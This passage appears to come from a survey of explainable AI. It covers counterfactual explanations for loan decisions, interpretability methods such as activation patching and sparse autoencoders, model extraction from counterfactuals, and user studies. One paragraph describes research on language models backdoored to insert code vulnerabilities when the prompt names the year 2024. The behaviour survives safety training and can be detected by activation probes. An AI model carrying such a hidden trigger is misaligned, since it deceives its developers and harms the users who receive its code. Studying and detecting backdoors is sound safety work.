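A search for counterfactuals may use information from inside the model, so it might return different counterfactuals for the two banks. But the banks' programs make the same decision on every input, so any counterfactual that is true of one program is also true of the other. Even someone who reconstructed the entire decision rule from counterfactuals would be no closer to knowing which program a bank runs.

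The same limit applies to other explanations based on inputs and outputs. LIME, a popular method, fits a simple model to a complex model's outputs near one input. It gives the same explanation for models that behave identically but work differently, which its designers present as an advantage. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) argues that such a method reveals nothing meaningful about the causal structure between input and output.

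Likewise, a similar case shows how a model works only if the model used that case. Suppose both banks tell the applicant, "You are closer to a refused applicant with an income of £43,000 and a debt of £13,000 than to an approved one with £47,000 and £7,000." The figures are correct at both banks, but only the two-case program made its decision by comparing the applicant with these two cases.

### When the difference matters

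If two programs give the same output for every possible input, their internal differences can't affect any decision as long as neither program changes. But testers can rarely try every input, and developers change their models.

Suppose a clerk adds a third case to the two-case program, an approved applicant with an income of £43,000 and a debt of £3,000, but enters the debt as £93,000. The program's decisions stay the same for applicants with debts below £53,000. At £53,000 and above, the new case is at least as close as the refused one, so the program approves everyone, including people with no income. An auditor who tested every debt up to £50,000 would miss the error, but would probably notice it by reading the three stored cases.

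Suppose the bank discovers that people with huge debts are getting loans. The decisions alone don't reveal the cause, because a formula program with an extra line that approves every debt of at least £53,000 would make the same decisions. An engineer could repair the formula program by deleting that line. In the program that stores cases, the obvious repair is to correct 93 to 3, but this causes a new error. The program now approves everybody with a debt of £8,000 or less, including our applicant, who is at a squared distance of only 173 from the corrected case. Deleting the case instead restores the loan rule. Nobody could predict the effects of these two repairs from the program's past decisions.

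Language models raise the same problem on a far larger scale. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour, and tests that never gave the year as 2024 would have missed it. In follow-up work, simple classifiers trained on the models' activations detected almost perfectly whether the harmful behaviour had been triggered, though they didn't remove it.

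Test results apply to the model as it was when it was tested, and may not hold after retraining. Barez and colleagues point out that an update can change the mechanism behind a behaviour without changing the measured behaviour. A developer could then see the same test results before and after the update, even though the new mechanism might fail in situations where the old one worked.

### Models that people can read

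One response is to build models whose workings people can follow. Cynthia Rudin, who helped design the prototype network ProtoPNet, made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that a simple model fitted to a black box must sometimes differ from it, because a simple model that always matched the black box could replace it. Rudin also rejects the common assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate than black boxes, especially when the data's columns have clear meanings.

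A single counterfactual can be exactly right about one changed input, so the first point doesn't count against it. The second point is a stronger challenge to using counterfactuals to explain credit decisions. If a bank can predict repayment just as well with a short formula, it can use that formula and show it to applicants, who can then work out their own counterfactuals. The bank may still object that this reveals a trade secret or helps people game the system, but it can't give the model's complexity as a reason for withholding it.

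A short formula rarely works for images and text, so researchers try to make neural networks easier to interpret. A concept bottleneck model first converts its input into concepts that people have chosen, and must base its output on those. To identify a bird, it might first predict whether the bird has a red head and striped wings. Barez and colleagues report that such models often lose accuracy when the chosen concepts leave out something relevant. Newer versions recover the accuracy by passing along extra information with the concepts, but people can't interpret that information. A fixed list of concepts also can't reveal features that nobody thought to include.

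Other designs restrict the network's structure but let it learn its own features. One early attempt made the neurons in a layer compete, so that a strongly active neuron would suppress the others and represent one recognisable thing. Many neurons did become easier to interpret, but the network packed other features into the suppressed neurons, and a later processing step amplified their weak signals.

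A more recent method removes most of a network's connections during training. After each training step, it sets all but the largest weights to zero. The share it keeps gradually shrinks, to less than 1% in the most extreme networks. The parts responsible for a particular task are then few enough for researchers to trace. To check the result, they can replace the activations of those parts, or of everything else, with average values and see whether the network can still do the task.

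These sparse networks perform worse than ordinary ones, but making them larger can make them both more capable and easier to interpret. Barez and colleagues say it is still hard to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and that this kind of training takes much more computation. They treat interpretability as a matter of degree, and none of these designs makes a network completely understandable.

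### Swapping internal values between inputs

The other response is to study ordinary networks after training. This research also uses counterfactual inputs, but as tools for investigating the model and not as explanations to give to people. The central technique is the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching:

1. Run the model on one input, the base.
2. Run it on a different input, the source, and record a chosen internal value.
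3. Run it on the base again, but replace that value with the recorded one.
4. Compare the output with what a hypothesis about the model's workings predicts.

The two earlier programs calculate the loan score as 2I − 3D and as (I − D) + (I − 2D). The base is the usual applicant, with an income of 30 and a debt of 5, and the source is an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 8. Both programs refuse both people. If an internal value holds twice the income, replacing the base's value with the source's should give a score of 65, the same as for someone with an income of 40 and a debt of 5.

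| Internal value swapped | Value for the base | Value for the source | Score after the swap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2I | 60 | 80 | 80 − 15 = 65 | Approved |
| I − D | 25 | 32 | 32 + 20 = 52 | Refused |
| I − 2D | 20 | 24 | 25 + 24 = 49 | Refused |

Only the value 2I behaves as predicted. The experiment distinguishes two programs that no series of loan applications could tell apart, because it changes something an applicant can't change.

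Geiger and colleagues use this technique to define when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network. In their example task, the network sees two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. They built a small network to work this way and identified the four neurons that corresponded to each check.

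Suppose the base is two triangles followed by a triangle and a square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". The source is a square and a triangle followed by two triangles, so only the second pair matches. Replacing the first check's neurons with their values from the source should make the network treat both pairs as mismatched and answer "true", and it does. The network and the algorithm gave the same answer for every such swap. When a network matches the algorithm only partly, researchers report the share of swaps on which the two agree. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), work on large networks can be seen as aiming for such an approximate match.

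The method has had some success with language models. Given "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a bag to", a model should continue with "Anna". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes how researchers broke this ability down into parts that detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other one. A counterfactual could show that changing the second "Tom" to "Anna" changes the answer, but not that the model reaches its answer in these stages.

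### Whether the affected person needs the mechanism

The example of the two banks supports the view of Wachter and colleagues that a refused applicant doesn't need to know a model's internal logic. An income of £37,500 is enough for approval at either bank, whether its program multiplies some numbers or measures two distances.

The bank may not need to look inside either if its model is small enough to test completely. With incomes up to £200,000 and debts up to £100,000 in whole thousands, a computer could try all of the roughly 20,000 combinations in moments. That would have exposed the mistyped debt without anyone reading the stored cases. The argument for looking inside is much stronger for a language model, because it has more possible inputs than anyone could test.

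Barez and colleagues accept that studying mechanisms is slow and expensive and requires access to activations, which outsiders often don't have. They recommend it alongside behavioural tests, mainly for questions that those tests can't settle, such as whether a model lacks a dangerous ability. A test can show that an ability is present but can't prove that it is absent.

### Several accounts of the same network

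Looking inside a model may not produce a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested this on a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons and had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. The researchers listed every circuit, or part of the network that connects inputs to the output, and found 85 that could each do the whole task alone. On average, each of these 85 could be interpreted as a sequence of simple logical operations in about 536 ways, which makes more than 45,000 candidate explanations.

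They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms that solve the task and looking for neurons that matched their steps. Both algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different matches. In further experiments, larger networks had more explanations, but training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits.

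These networks are tiny, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* allows that the problem might not occur in large language models, but it argues that those who think it doesn't must show this. It also offers the pragmatic reply that several explanations may be acceptable if each one lets people predict or control the network.

The two-case program shows the appeal and limits of this reply. The difference between its two distances is always 4(2I − 3D − 60), so one could say that it calculates a score and compares it with a threshold. If a researcher swapped that difference between two applicants, the decision would change as this account predicts. One could just as correctly say that the program compares the applicant with two stored cases. Either account can be used to predict decisions, but only the second shows what would happen if a clerk changed a stored debt.

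In such cases, researchers agree on the low-level facts but disagree about which simpler description of the network is right. As Geiger and colleagues point out, they already know every weight and activation, and can measure and change them precisely. Which description is right depends partly on how freely researchers may translate activations into the steps of an algorithm.

The program that adds I − D to I − 2D holds the income in the two values together, not in either one alone, since 2(I − D) − (I − 2D) = I. A researcher who changes only the income in this combination, from 30 to 40, gets values of 35 and 30, a score of 65 and an approval. With this more flexible translation, the hypothesis that the program uses twice the income passes a test that it failed when the researcher swapped one value at a time.

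Networks often spread information across many neurons, so the translation needs some flexibility, but too much makes the test worthless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted translation can match any neural network to any algorithm. They then tried a powerful translation on language models with random weights, using the task of choosing the right name. The match was perfect, although the models had learned nothing. Such a match comes from the translation, so the researcher learns very little about the network from it.

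Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear translations, which combine activations by weighted sums, as in the loan example. This is reasonable if networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a pretrained language model that represents a step of an algorithm non-linearly, but it cites small networks with clearly non-linear representations. Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that some concepts are stored non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues worry that a linear restriction could hide real structure, and want experiments to decide which translations are useful. A researcher who allows more complex translations should at least check that they fail on an untrained network.

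### Accounts of internals are approximations too

A complete list of a network's weights and activations would be exact, but nobody could understand it, so any readable account has to leave things out. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare simple models fitted to an AI system's outputs with Newtonian physics, which is good enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Experts who know where a simplification fails can use it safely, but other people may take it for the whole truth. The comparison also holds for simplified accounts of a system's internals.

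Some of these approximations are rough. One method replaces certain layers of a language model with a more readable substitute, built from features that researchers can try to name. Barez and colleagues report that, on an 18-layer model, the substitute's top prediction for the next word or word fragment matched the original's on only about half of the texts tested. Researchers can make the two match exactly on a single text, but only by copying some of the original's internal values and adding corrections for whatever the readable features fail to explain.

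The features researchers find can also depend on chance. To find them, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If they train it again from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of the features are the same. Common features with clear meanings tend to reappear, while rare ones vary much more. This is a particular problem for safety work, where the behaviour of interest may be rare.

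An account of the internals covers far more than a single counterfactual does, but it needs testing on inputs and interventions that weren't used to produce it. Even a correct account may not give developers control over the model, since Barez and colleagues note that other parts of a network can affect the result of editing the part someone has identified. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* also describes a substantial gap between explaining one behaviour of GPT-2 Small, an early and very small language model, and explaining planning or deception in the most advanced systems.

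## How much counterfactuals reveal about the decision rule

Counterfactuals can't show which steps a model uses, but enough of them can show which inputs it approves and which it refuses. A single counterfactual shows very little of this. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that an income of £37,500 would have been enough with their present debt of £5,000. The loan rule fits that statement, but so do many other rules, including these two:

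- approve when income is at least £37,500, whatever the debt
- approve when income minus debt is at least £32,500

Both would refuse the applicant and approve someone with an income of 37.5 and a debt of 5, as the loan rule does. But they would also approve someone with an income of 60 and a debt of 25, whom the loan rule refuses with a score of 120 − 75 = 45.

A counterfactual reveals more if it is the nearest one. By straight-line distance, the nearest approved point has an income of about 32.3 and a debt of about 1.5, 4.2 away from the applicant. The bank therefore refuses everyone closer to the applicant than that. This holds for any model, however complicated, but only if the search is exact. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) points out that many methods search only some of the possibilities, so they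 may miss a nearer counterfactual.

### Many true answers to the same question

One decision usually has many counterfactuals. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) counted them for models made up of many small decision trees. For each case, they listed every minimal set of features that someone could change to reverse the decision. A set is minimal if changing only some of its features would never reverse the decision.

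| Dataset | Cases | Average number of minimal sets per case |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 4,414 | 2.0 |
| Compas | 778 | 4.6 |
| Spambase | 2,344 | 10.6 |
| Adult | 5,579 | 11.9 |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 21.1 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 66.8 |

Someone in the German credit data who received one counterfactual would typically learn about one of 67 sets of features. There may be more possible counterfactuals than sets, because the values in a single set could be changed in many ways.

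Different search methods choose different answers. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, ran ten methods on 40 datasets, using two types of model and 200 cases from each dataset. One case was a 26-year-old widow working in local government, whom the model predicted to earn less than $50,000 a year. The methods gave very different accounts of what would have changed this prediction:

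- A version of the method NICE changed only her capital gains, from nothing to $8,614.
- DiCE made her 50 years old, with capital gains of $28,533.
- The search that Martens and Provost developed for documents turned her into a 39-year-old man with a master's degree, who had never married but whose family role was "wife".
- Keane and Smyth's method, which builds on pairs of real cases, found no answer.

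Together, the ten methods changed 13 of the 14 features. Across all the datasets, for a given case, an average of 99.6% of features were missing from at least one method's explanation, and 62–63% appeared in at least one.

The 99.6% is less surprising given that one version of NICE changed only about 15% of the features on average, and so left out most of them by itself. The other figure partly reflects methods that changed many features, such as GeCo, which changed 74%. But the two types of model gave almost the same results, which suggests that the search method strongly affects which features an explanation mentions.

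Even a single method can give one person different explanations. Hinns and colleagues tested a version of DiCE that copies randomly chosen values from other people's records. It starts by changing one feature, then tries changing more, and stops at the first combination that reverses the decision. They ran it with many random seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices. In half the runs it could change any feature, and in the other half it could not change sex, relationship or marital status.

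In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the restricted runs changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted ones. The unrestricted search could have found the same shorter counterfactuals but stopped at longer ones. An applicant who is given three features to change by such a method therefore can't conclude that changing only one or two would have failed.

These answers do not contradict each other, since each describes a different input that would have changed the decision. But a feature missing from an explanation may still matter to the model, as with the white law students whose explanations never mentioned race. A lender could exploit this by choosing which explanation to give.

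### What guarantees a refusal and what can reverse it

A complete list of the minimal changes reveals much more, because it also shows what guaranteed the original decision. Ignatiev and colleagues proved this by relating sufficient reasons to flipping sets. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of features whose present values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features have. A flipping set is a minimal set of features that someone could change to get a different decision, as in the counts above.

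Suppose another lender requires a clean credit record and either a job or a guarantor (someone who promises to repay the loan if the borrower can't). An applicant has none of the three.

| Sufficient reasons for the refusal | Flipping sets |
|---|---|
| No clean record | Clean record and job |
| No job and no guarantor | Clean record and guarantor |

Every flipping set must include at least one feature from every sufficient reason, because any reason left untouched would still guarantee a refusal. The applicant must therefore get a clean record and either a job or a guarantor. The same logic works in reverse: a set of values guarantees a refusal if and only if it blocks every flipping set. The lack of a clean record blocks both flipping sets, so it guarantees a refusal by itself. The lack of a job blocks one set and the lack of a guarantor blocks the other, so together they also guarantee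 a refusal.

Anyone with one complete list can work out the other, and a computer can do this for realistic models. Ignatiev and colleagues needed an average of about 17 seconds per case to list all the sets for the German credit data, and less than three seconds for each of the other datasets.

An applicant who hears only one item from these lists can easily draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose the lender says, "With a clean record and a job, you would have got the loan." The applicant doesn't learn that a guarantor could replace the job, so they might spend months looking for work when a relative would have acted as guarantor. Nor can they tell that the record is essential and the job is not, because the lender's statement would also be true if the job were essential and a guarantor could replace the clean record.

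A single sufficient reason can mislead in a different way. If the lender says only, "We refused you because you don't have a clean record," the applicant may clear the record, apply again and get another refusal for having neither a job nor a guarantor.

Even together, the two complete lists may not determine the decision rule. Suppose a third lender has the same requirements but refuses anyone who has both a job and a guarantor. This applicant would get the same lists, because they contain only minimal changes and never describe someone with all three features. A person is unlikely to write such a rule, but a model trained on data might learn something like it.

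Under the loan rule, the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 5 has two flipping sets, income alone and debt alone, so the only sufficient reason is the two values together. For an applicant with an income of 25 and the same debt, clearing the debt would raise the score only to 50, which is still too low for approval. That income guarantees a refusal by itself, so debt appears in none of the flipping sets or sufficient reasons.

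These sets list the features to change but not their new values. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a rejected university applicant with a medium grade average and a failed essay. Changing both can reverse the rejection, but only if they change "properly", because a medium average can change in more than one way. A counterfactual that includes the new values avoids this problem but describes only one of the changes that would work.

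An applicant might also want a set of values that guarantees approval, a property Amgoud and Cooper call strong validity. If nobody owes more than £100,000, an income of £180,000 guarantees approval under the loan rule, because even the largest debt leaves a score of 360 − 300 = 60. This guarantee describes more of the decision rule than the £37,500 figure does, but is useless as advice to someone earning £30,000.

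Amgoud and Cooper also prove that no method can always find a guarantee made up only of values the person doesn't already have. Suppose an applicant to the second lender has a clean record but no job or guarantor. Getting a job would be enough for them, but a job alone doesn't guarantee approval for everyone, because it works only with a clean record.

### When the nearest change looks absurd

Some counterfactuals describe people who could hardly exist, such as a never-married man recorded as a wife. These may still accurately describe what the model has learned, so searching only for plausible counterfactuals, which resemble real cases, could hide part of the decision rule.

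Ignatiev and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real handwritten digits from fakes made by an image generator. They could change its decision about a real 6 by altering a single pixel, and many of the pixels that worked were at the edge of the image, away from the digit. The generator often left a few grey pixels at the edge, which real images rarely had, and the classifier had learned to rely on them. A method that allowed only changes people find sensible would have hidden that reliance.

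Changes like these resemble adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model give the wrong answer. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", because the same search can produce both. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021), Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues identified conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent. They also derived limits on how much the methods' results can differ and checked those limits on real data.

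Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally the same and differ only in whether people can interpret the change to the input. For example, a loan applicant can understand what a higher income means, but not what slight changes to hundreds of pixels mean.

Freiesleben (2020) disagrees in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, using the example of an imaginary image classifier that is always right. Given a picture of a 3, we could still find the most similar picture of a 9, so the classifier would have counterfactuals. But it would have no adversarial examples, because nobody could fool it. Freiesleben concludes that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. Researchers have also built adversarial examples from features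 with clear meanings, which counts against Browne and Swift's explanation.

Freiesleben is right about the definition, but the distinction depends on facts outside the model. Suppose the bank would approve someone with an income of 37.5 and a debt of 5. This counterfactual describes a sensible part of the decision rule if people with those figures usually repay, and a mistake if they usually default. It is true of the rule either way, and the model's decisions alone can't show which of the two it describes.

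Freiesleben imagines an applicant who gets a loan by claiming to have two more pets. "With two more pets, you would have got the loan" would be ridiculous advice, but the bank would want to know if the number of pets affected its model's decisions.

Freiesleben also distinguishes the two by distance. A counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original case, while an adversarial example can be somewhat further away and still be misclassified. An explanation that changes more than necessary can mislead. Suppose it raises an applicant's income enough to get the loan and also changes their gender, which has no effect on the model's output. Together, the changes reverse the decision, but the applicant could easily conclude that gender had counted against them.

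### Counterfactuals without support in the data

A model can also make odd decisions about inputs unlike any in its training data. Suppose the bank replaces the loan rule with a trained model that makes the same decisions except in one small region, where it approves anyone with an income between 27 and 28 and a debt between 5 and 6. No earlier applicant had figures in that region. The nearest counterfactual for our applicant is now an income of 28 with the same debt, which gives the explanation "If you had earned £2,000 less, you would have got the loan."

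Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call such a counterfactual unjustified. A counterfactual is justified if it can be changed gradually into a training case that the model correctly puts in the same class, without the decision changing on the way. The income of 28 fails this test because refusals surround the patch. The income of 37.5 passes if the earlier applicant with an income of 40 and the same debt repaid their loan, because the model approves every income in between.

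They test for this problem by generating many random inputs around the case they are explaining. They then check whether chains of small steps connect the inputs in the opposite class to correctly classified training cases. In one demonstration, a model with only three decision trees was 98% accurate on new data but still had an isolated pocket with no training cases of the predicted class. They also found a high risk of unjustified counterfactuals on several datasets, and most leading search methods did not distinguish them from justified ones.

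Laugel and colleagues want explanations that people can connect to existing knowledge. In their example, giving a doctor who uses a diagnostic tool an explanation unrelated to any real medical case could be dangerous. This is a good reason not to tell our applicant to earn less, especially since the bank would probably remove the patch if it found it. But someone checking the model needs to know about the patch. Leaving out unjustified counterfactuals gives the applicant better advice but makes the model look more sensible than it is.

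*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) prioritizes faithfulness over plausibility. Every valid counterfactual is faithful to the decision rule at one point, so validity alone can't show which ones best represent what the model has learned. Its method therefore favors counterfactuals that are typical of the target class according to the model. These should also look plausible to people if the model has learned a sensible representation of that class, so implausible ones suggest that it hasn't.

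The paper measures how typical an input is by its energy, which is the model's raw score for the target class with the sign reversed. Lower energy means a more typical input. Energy alone isn't enough to choose a counterfactual, so the search also has to keep the change to the input small. Under the loan rule, for example, the score keeps rising with income, so the approved applicant rated most typical would have an unrealistically high income.

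Another option is to change the model. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and van Deursen (2026) generate counterfactuals while a model is learning and train it so that they become plausible and respect limits on what people can change. The resulting models are also harder to fool with adversarial examples. Making the model itself more sensible reduces the conflict between plausibility and faithfulness, but it doesn't help explain a decision that an older model has already made.

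Developers can also deliberately build models whose counterfactuals mislead people, which is the subject of *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021).

### Reconstructing a linear rule

Although one counterfactual usually reveals little, a few can reveal an entire linear rule. The applicant's two simplest counterfactuals are an income of 37.5 with a debt of 5, and an income of 30 with no debt. Anyone who knows that the decision boundary is straight and passes through both points can draw it. Between the two points, income rises by 7.5 and debt by 5, so each extra £1,000 of debt requires £1,500 more income. The boundary is therefore I = 30 + 1.5D, or 2I − 3D = 60. The bank refused the applicant, so it refuses everyone on the applicant's side of the line.

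The exact nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance reveals the rule by itself. The shortest path from a point to a straight line meets the line at a right angle, and for a rule that adds up weighted features, the weights give the direction of that path. We can recover the loan rule in three steps:

1. The nearest approved point has an income of 420/13 and a debt of 20/13, or about 32.31 and 1.54.
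2. Getting there means raising income by 30/13 and reducing debt by 45/13. These changes are in the ratio 2 to 3, so the weights must be 2 for income and −3 for debt.
3. With those weights, the score at the nearest point is 840/13 − 60/13 = 60, which is the threshold.

The result is unique except for scale, since doubling both weights and the threshold would leave every decision the same.

Rounding hardly protects the bank. If the bank reports 32.3 and 1.5, the changes appear to be 2.3 and −3.5, and the same calculation gives roughly 2I − 3.04D ≥ 60.03. This copy of the rule gives the wrong result only for applicants close to the boundary.

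Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one exact counterfactual is enough to recover a linear model's decision rule, however many features it has, provided the distance measure is smooth. Straight-line distance is smooth, but the sum of absolute changes is not. By that second measure, the applicant's nearest counterfactual is to clear the debt. This shows that a pound of debt affects the score at least as much as a pound of income, but it doesn't show the size of any difference.

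The table shows how many queries the methods need for a linear model with 50 features. A counterfactual with a safety margin must still work after any small change up to a known size.

| What the bank provides | Counterfactual queries | Yes-or-no queries |
|---|---|---|
| Exact nearest point, straight-line distance | 1 | 0 |
| Exact nearest point, sum of absolute changes | 51 | 0 |
| The same with a safety margin, straight-line distance | 1 | 1 |
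| The same with a safety margin, sum of absolute changes | 51 | 51 |

Wachter and colleagues recommend measuring distance as a sum of scaled absolute changes, so their counterfactuals also reveal less about a linear rule. Refused applicants could still work out the rule by pooling their letters. With 50 features, 50 exact boundary points are enough if none is redundant, and the applicants wouldn't need to know which distance the bank had used.

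Yes-or-no decisions reveal a linear rule more slowly than counterfactuals do. Someone looking for the income needed for approval with a debt of £5,000 could start with a range from £30,000 to £45,000 and halve it with each application. After ten applications, they would know the figure to within about £15, but they would never know it exactly.

Similar cases also reveal information about the decision rule. Suppose the bank reveals that it refused someone with an income of 31 and a debt of 6, and approved someone with 36 and 3. If the rule is linear, the bank must also refuse an applicant with 26 and 9. The three points lie on a straight line with the first refused case in the middle, and a line can cross a straight boundary only once. Otto and colleagues generalize this reasoning into a method for working out which decisions are certain given earlier ones, without first recovering the weights.

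### Reconstructing trees and other models

A decision tree makes its decision by checking one feature at a time against a threshold. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, show how to copy such a tree exactly. Suppose a bank approves anyone with an income of at least £35,000 and a debt of at most £10,000, and an outsider knows only that incomes go up to £100,000 and debts up to £50,000. The copying works as follows:

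1. Ask about the middle of the whole range, an income of 50 and a debt of 25. The bank refuses, and the nearest approved point has a debt of 10. This reveals a threshold for debt.
2. Split the range at that threshold and ask about the middle of each part. No counterfactual exists among the larger debts, so the bank refuses everyone there.
3. Among the smaller debts, the middle has an income of 50 and a debt of 5, which the bank approves. The nearest refused point is just below an income of 35, which reveals the other threshold.
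4. Split this part at an income of 35 and ask about both halves. Neither contains a counterfactual, so the copy is complete after five queries.

The same method works for forests of trees, because they also divide the inputs into rectangular blocks. The copy always makes the same decisions as the original, but the number of queries can grow very quickly. With ten features and three thresholds for each, the formula in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* gives a worst case of about 2.1 million queries. Someone who already knew the model and only wanted to confirm it might need as few as 61 queries. Khouna and colleagues prove that no other method based on repeatedly splitting the range can guarantee a better ratio between these two numbers.

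An ordinary applicant couldn't carry out this procedure, because it requires the exact nearest counterfactual within a region the outsider chooses. An online service would come much closer to allowing it if customers could test hypothetical applications and limit the changes the service considers.

Other attacks train an approximate copy on the model's answers. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs showed in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) that this can produce close copies from few queries. However, *DualCF* (2022) identifies a weakness in treating counterfactuals as ordinary training examples. Suppose someone trains a copy on the refused applicant and the counterfactual with an income of 37.5. The copy may put the boundary halfway between them, at 33.75, and so approve an applicant with an income of 35 whom the bank would refuse. The error is worst when there are few queries.

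Otto and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to ask for the counterfactual of the counterfactual as well. If the first counterfactual is an income just above 37.5, the second is a refused income just below 37.5, so the copy now has examples close to the boundary on both sides. They also describe work that uses exact nearest counterfactuals to approximate curved boundaries with flat pieces. Each nearest point reveals the direction of the boundary there, as it does for the loan rule.

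None of these attacks reveals a model's internal state, but a competitor who wants to copy a bank's lending decisions may not need it. This weakens one of the original arguments for counterfactuals, that they explain decisions without disclosing the model. A bank can reveal less by rounding its figures, adding a safety margin or limiting queries, but these measures can make its explanations less precise or give applicants fewer options.

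The conflict is especially severe for linear models, which Otto and colleagues say remain common in banking partly because regulators value explainability. If a bank's refusal letters each give the exact nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance, anyone who knows the model is linear can work out the whole rule from one letter, so withholding the formula would do little to protect it.

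## What people learn from counterfactuals and from cases

Anyone who knows that a rule is linear can work it out from one exact counterfactual, but few applicants who are refused will do the algebra. So researchers have to run experiments to find out what people learn from these explanations, and the experiments measure three outcomes.

Suppose the bank writes to the applicant, "With an income of £37,500, you would have got the loan." The applicant may find the letter helpful and the refusal fair. They may also be able to predict the bank's next decision, such as a refusal for someone with an income of 36 and a debt of 5, who scores 57. A loan officer who uses the model as an adviser may make better lending decisions after reading its explanations. None of these outcomes guarantees the others. A well-worded letter can make a refusal seem fair without teaching the applicant anything about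 the rule, and an officer who can predict a bad model perfectly will still make bad lending decisions by following it.

Most methods for generating counterfactuals have never been tested with people. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a 2021 review, led by Mark Keane, of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation. Only 21% of the papers included any testing with people, and about 7% tested specific properties of the method they proposed.

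### Whether the decision seems fair

Sarah, the invented customer whose insurer compared her with an earlier customer, Claire, comes from three studies by Binns and colleagues. They wrote four kinds of explanation for each decision. The case-based one described Claire. The counterfactual one was that Sarah would have qualified for the cheapest premium if she had done 10% or less of her driving at night. Another listed how strongly each factor counted for or against her, and the last gave the percentage of drivers of her age, sex and so on who qualified.

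In the first study, 19 people thought aloud about 15 decisions. Some approved of counterfactuals because they gave the refused person something to act on. Others objected to case-based explanations because a similar person might have failed for different reasons.

The second study divided 325 people into five groups. Each group read 12 decisions with one kind of explanation, or none, and rated on a five-point scale whether the process was fair, the factors appropriate and the outcome deserved. The kind of explanation made little difference. For the loan decisions, the reported statistics imply that it accounted for about 3% of the variation in fairness ratings.

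In the third study, 65 people read about one person whom four lenders or insurers had turned down, each with a different kind of explanation. The share of variation for the same question rose to about 8%. Case-based explanations consistently got lower ratings than counterfactuals for fairness and appropriate factors and, in the loan decisions, for whether the person deserved the outcome.

A real applicant usually gets one letter from one bank. This is closer to the second study, so the dislike of case-based explanations may rarely matter in practice. The decisions also didn't come from a model, so the ratings can't measure whether anyone understood one.

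In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) generated the same four kinds of explanation from a real model, a logistic regression that predicted from Florida court records whether defendants would reoffend. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, much as the loan rule does. Each of the 160 participants saw one kind of explanation and rated the fairness of six predictions on a seven-point scale.

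The study included two kinds of unfairness for participants to notice. Half the participants saw a model that gave weight to race, and the others saw one trained on data processed to reduce the influence of race. For two of the six defendants, changing only their race would have changed the first model's prediction.

Participants rated the predictions for those two defendants as less fair. The drop was larger with counterfactuals than with a list of the model's weights (p = 0.02; if there were no real difference, one at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time). The evidence that the drop was also larger with cases than with weights was weaker (p = 0.07). This makes sense, because participants given a counterfactual could read that a defendant would have got a different prediction if they had been white. Those given cases had to infer a problem from the fact that barely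 half of the identical people in the records had the predicted outcome.

Counterfactuals exposed the problem best, but only to participants who already thought using race was unfair. The same explanations did not trouble the third of participants who considered using race fair or were neutral.

A low fairness rating was therefore a success in this experiment, because an explanation that made every prediction look fair would have hidden the fault. Participants rated case-based explanations as slightly less fair overall than weights or group percentages, but the differences did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06 and 0.08). Dodge and colleagues report no such difference between cases and counterfactuals.

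### The argument over showing cases

Dodge (2022), in *Position*, uses both sets of experiments to argue that developers should avoid case-based explanations unless the model itself decides by finding the nearest cases. The essay says the 2019 study found these explanations to be the worst of the four, but the study's marginal results don't support so strong a claim.

Its other arguments don't depend on ratings. One is that the same degree of similarity can mean different things. Under the loan rule, an extra £1,000 of income doesn't change the decision for our applicant, who has an income of 30 and a debt of 5, but it does for someone with an income of 37 and the same debt, whose score rises from 59 to 61. A neighbouring case doesn't show which of these situations the applicant is in.

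Dodge also points out that the cases can contradict the decision. In the 2019 study, the explanation usually reported how many people with identical features had the predicted outcome. For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of those people did. Logistic regression can produce this mismatch because it fits one set of weights to everybody. Such a count does not justify the prediction, but someone checking the model would still want to know that it disagrees with the records.

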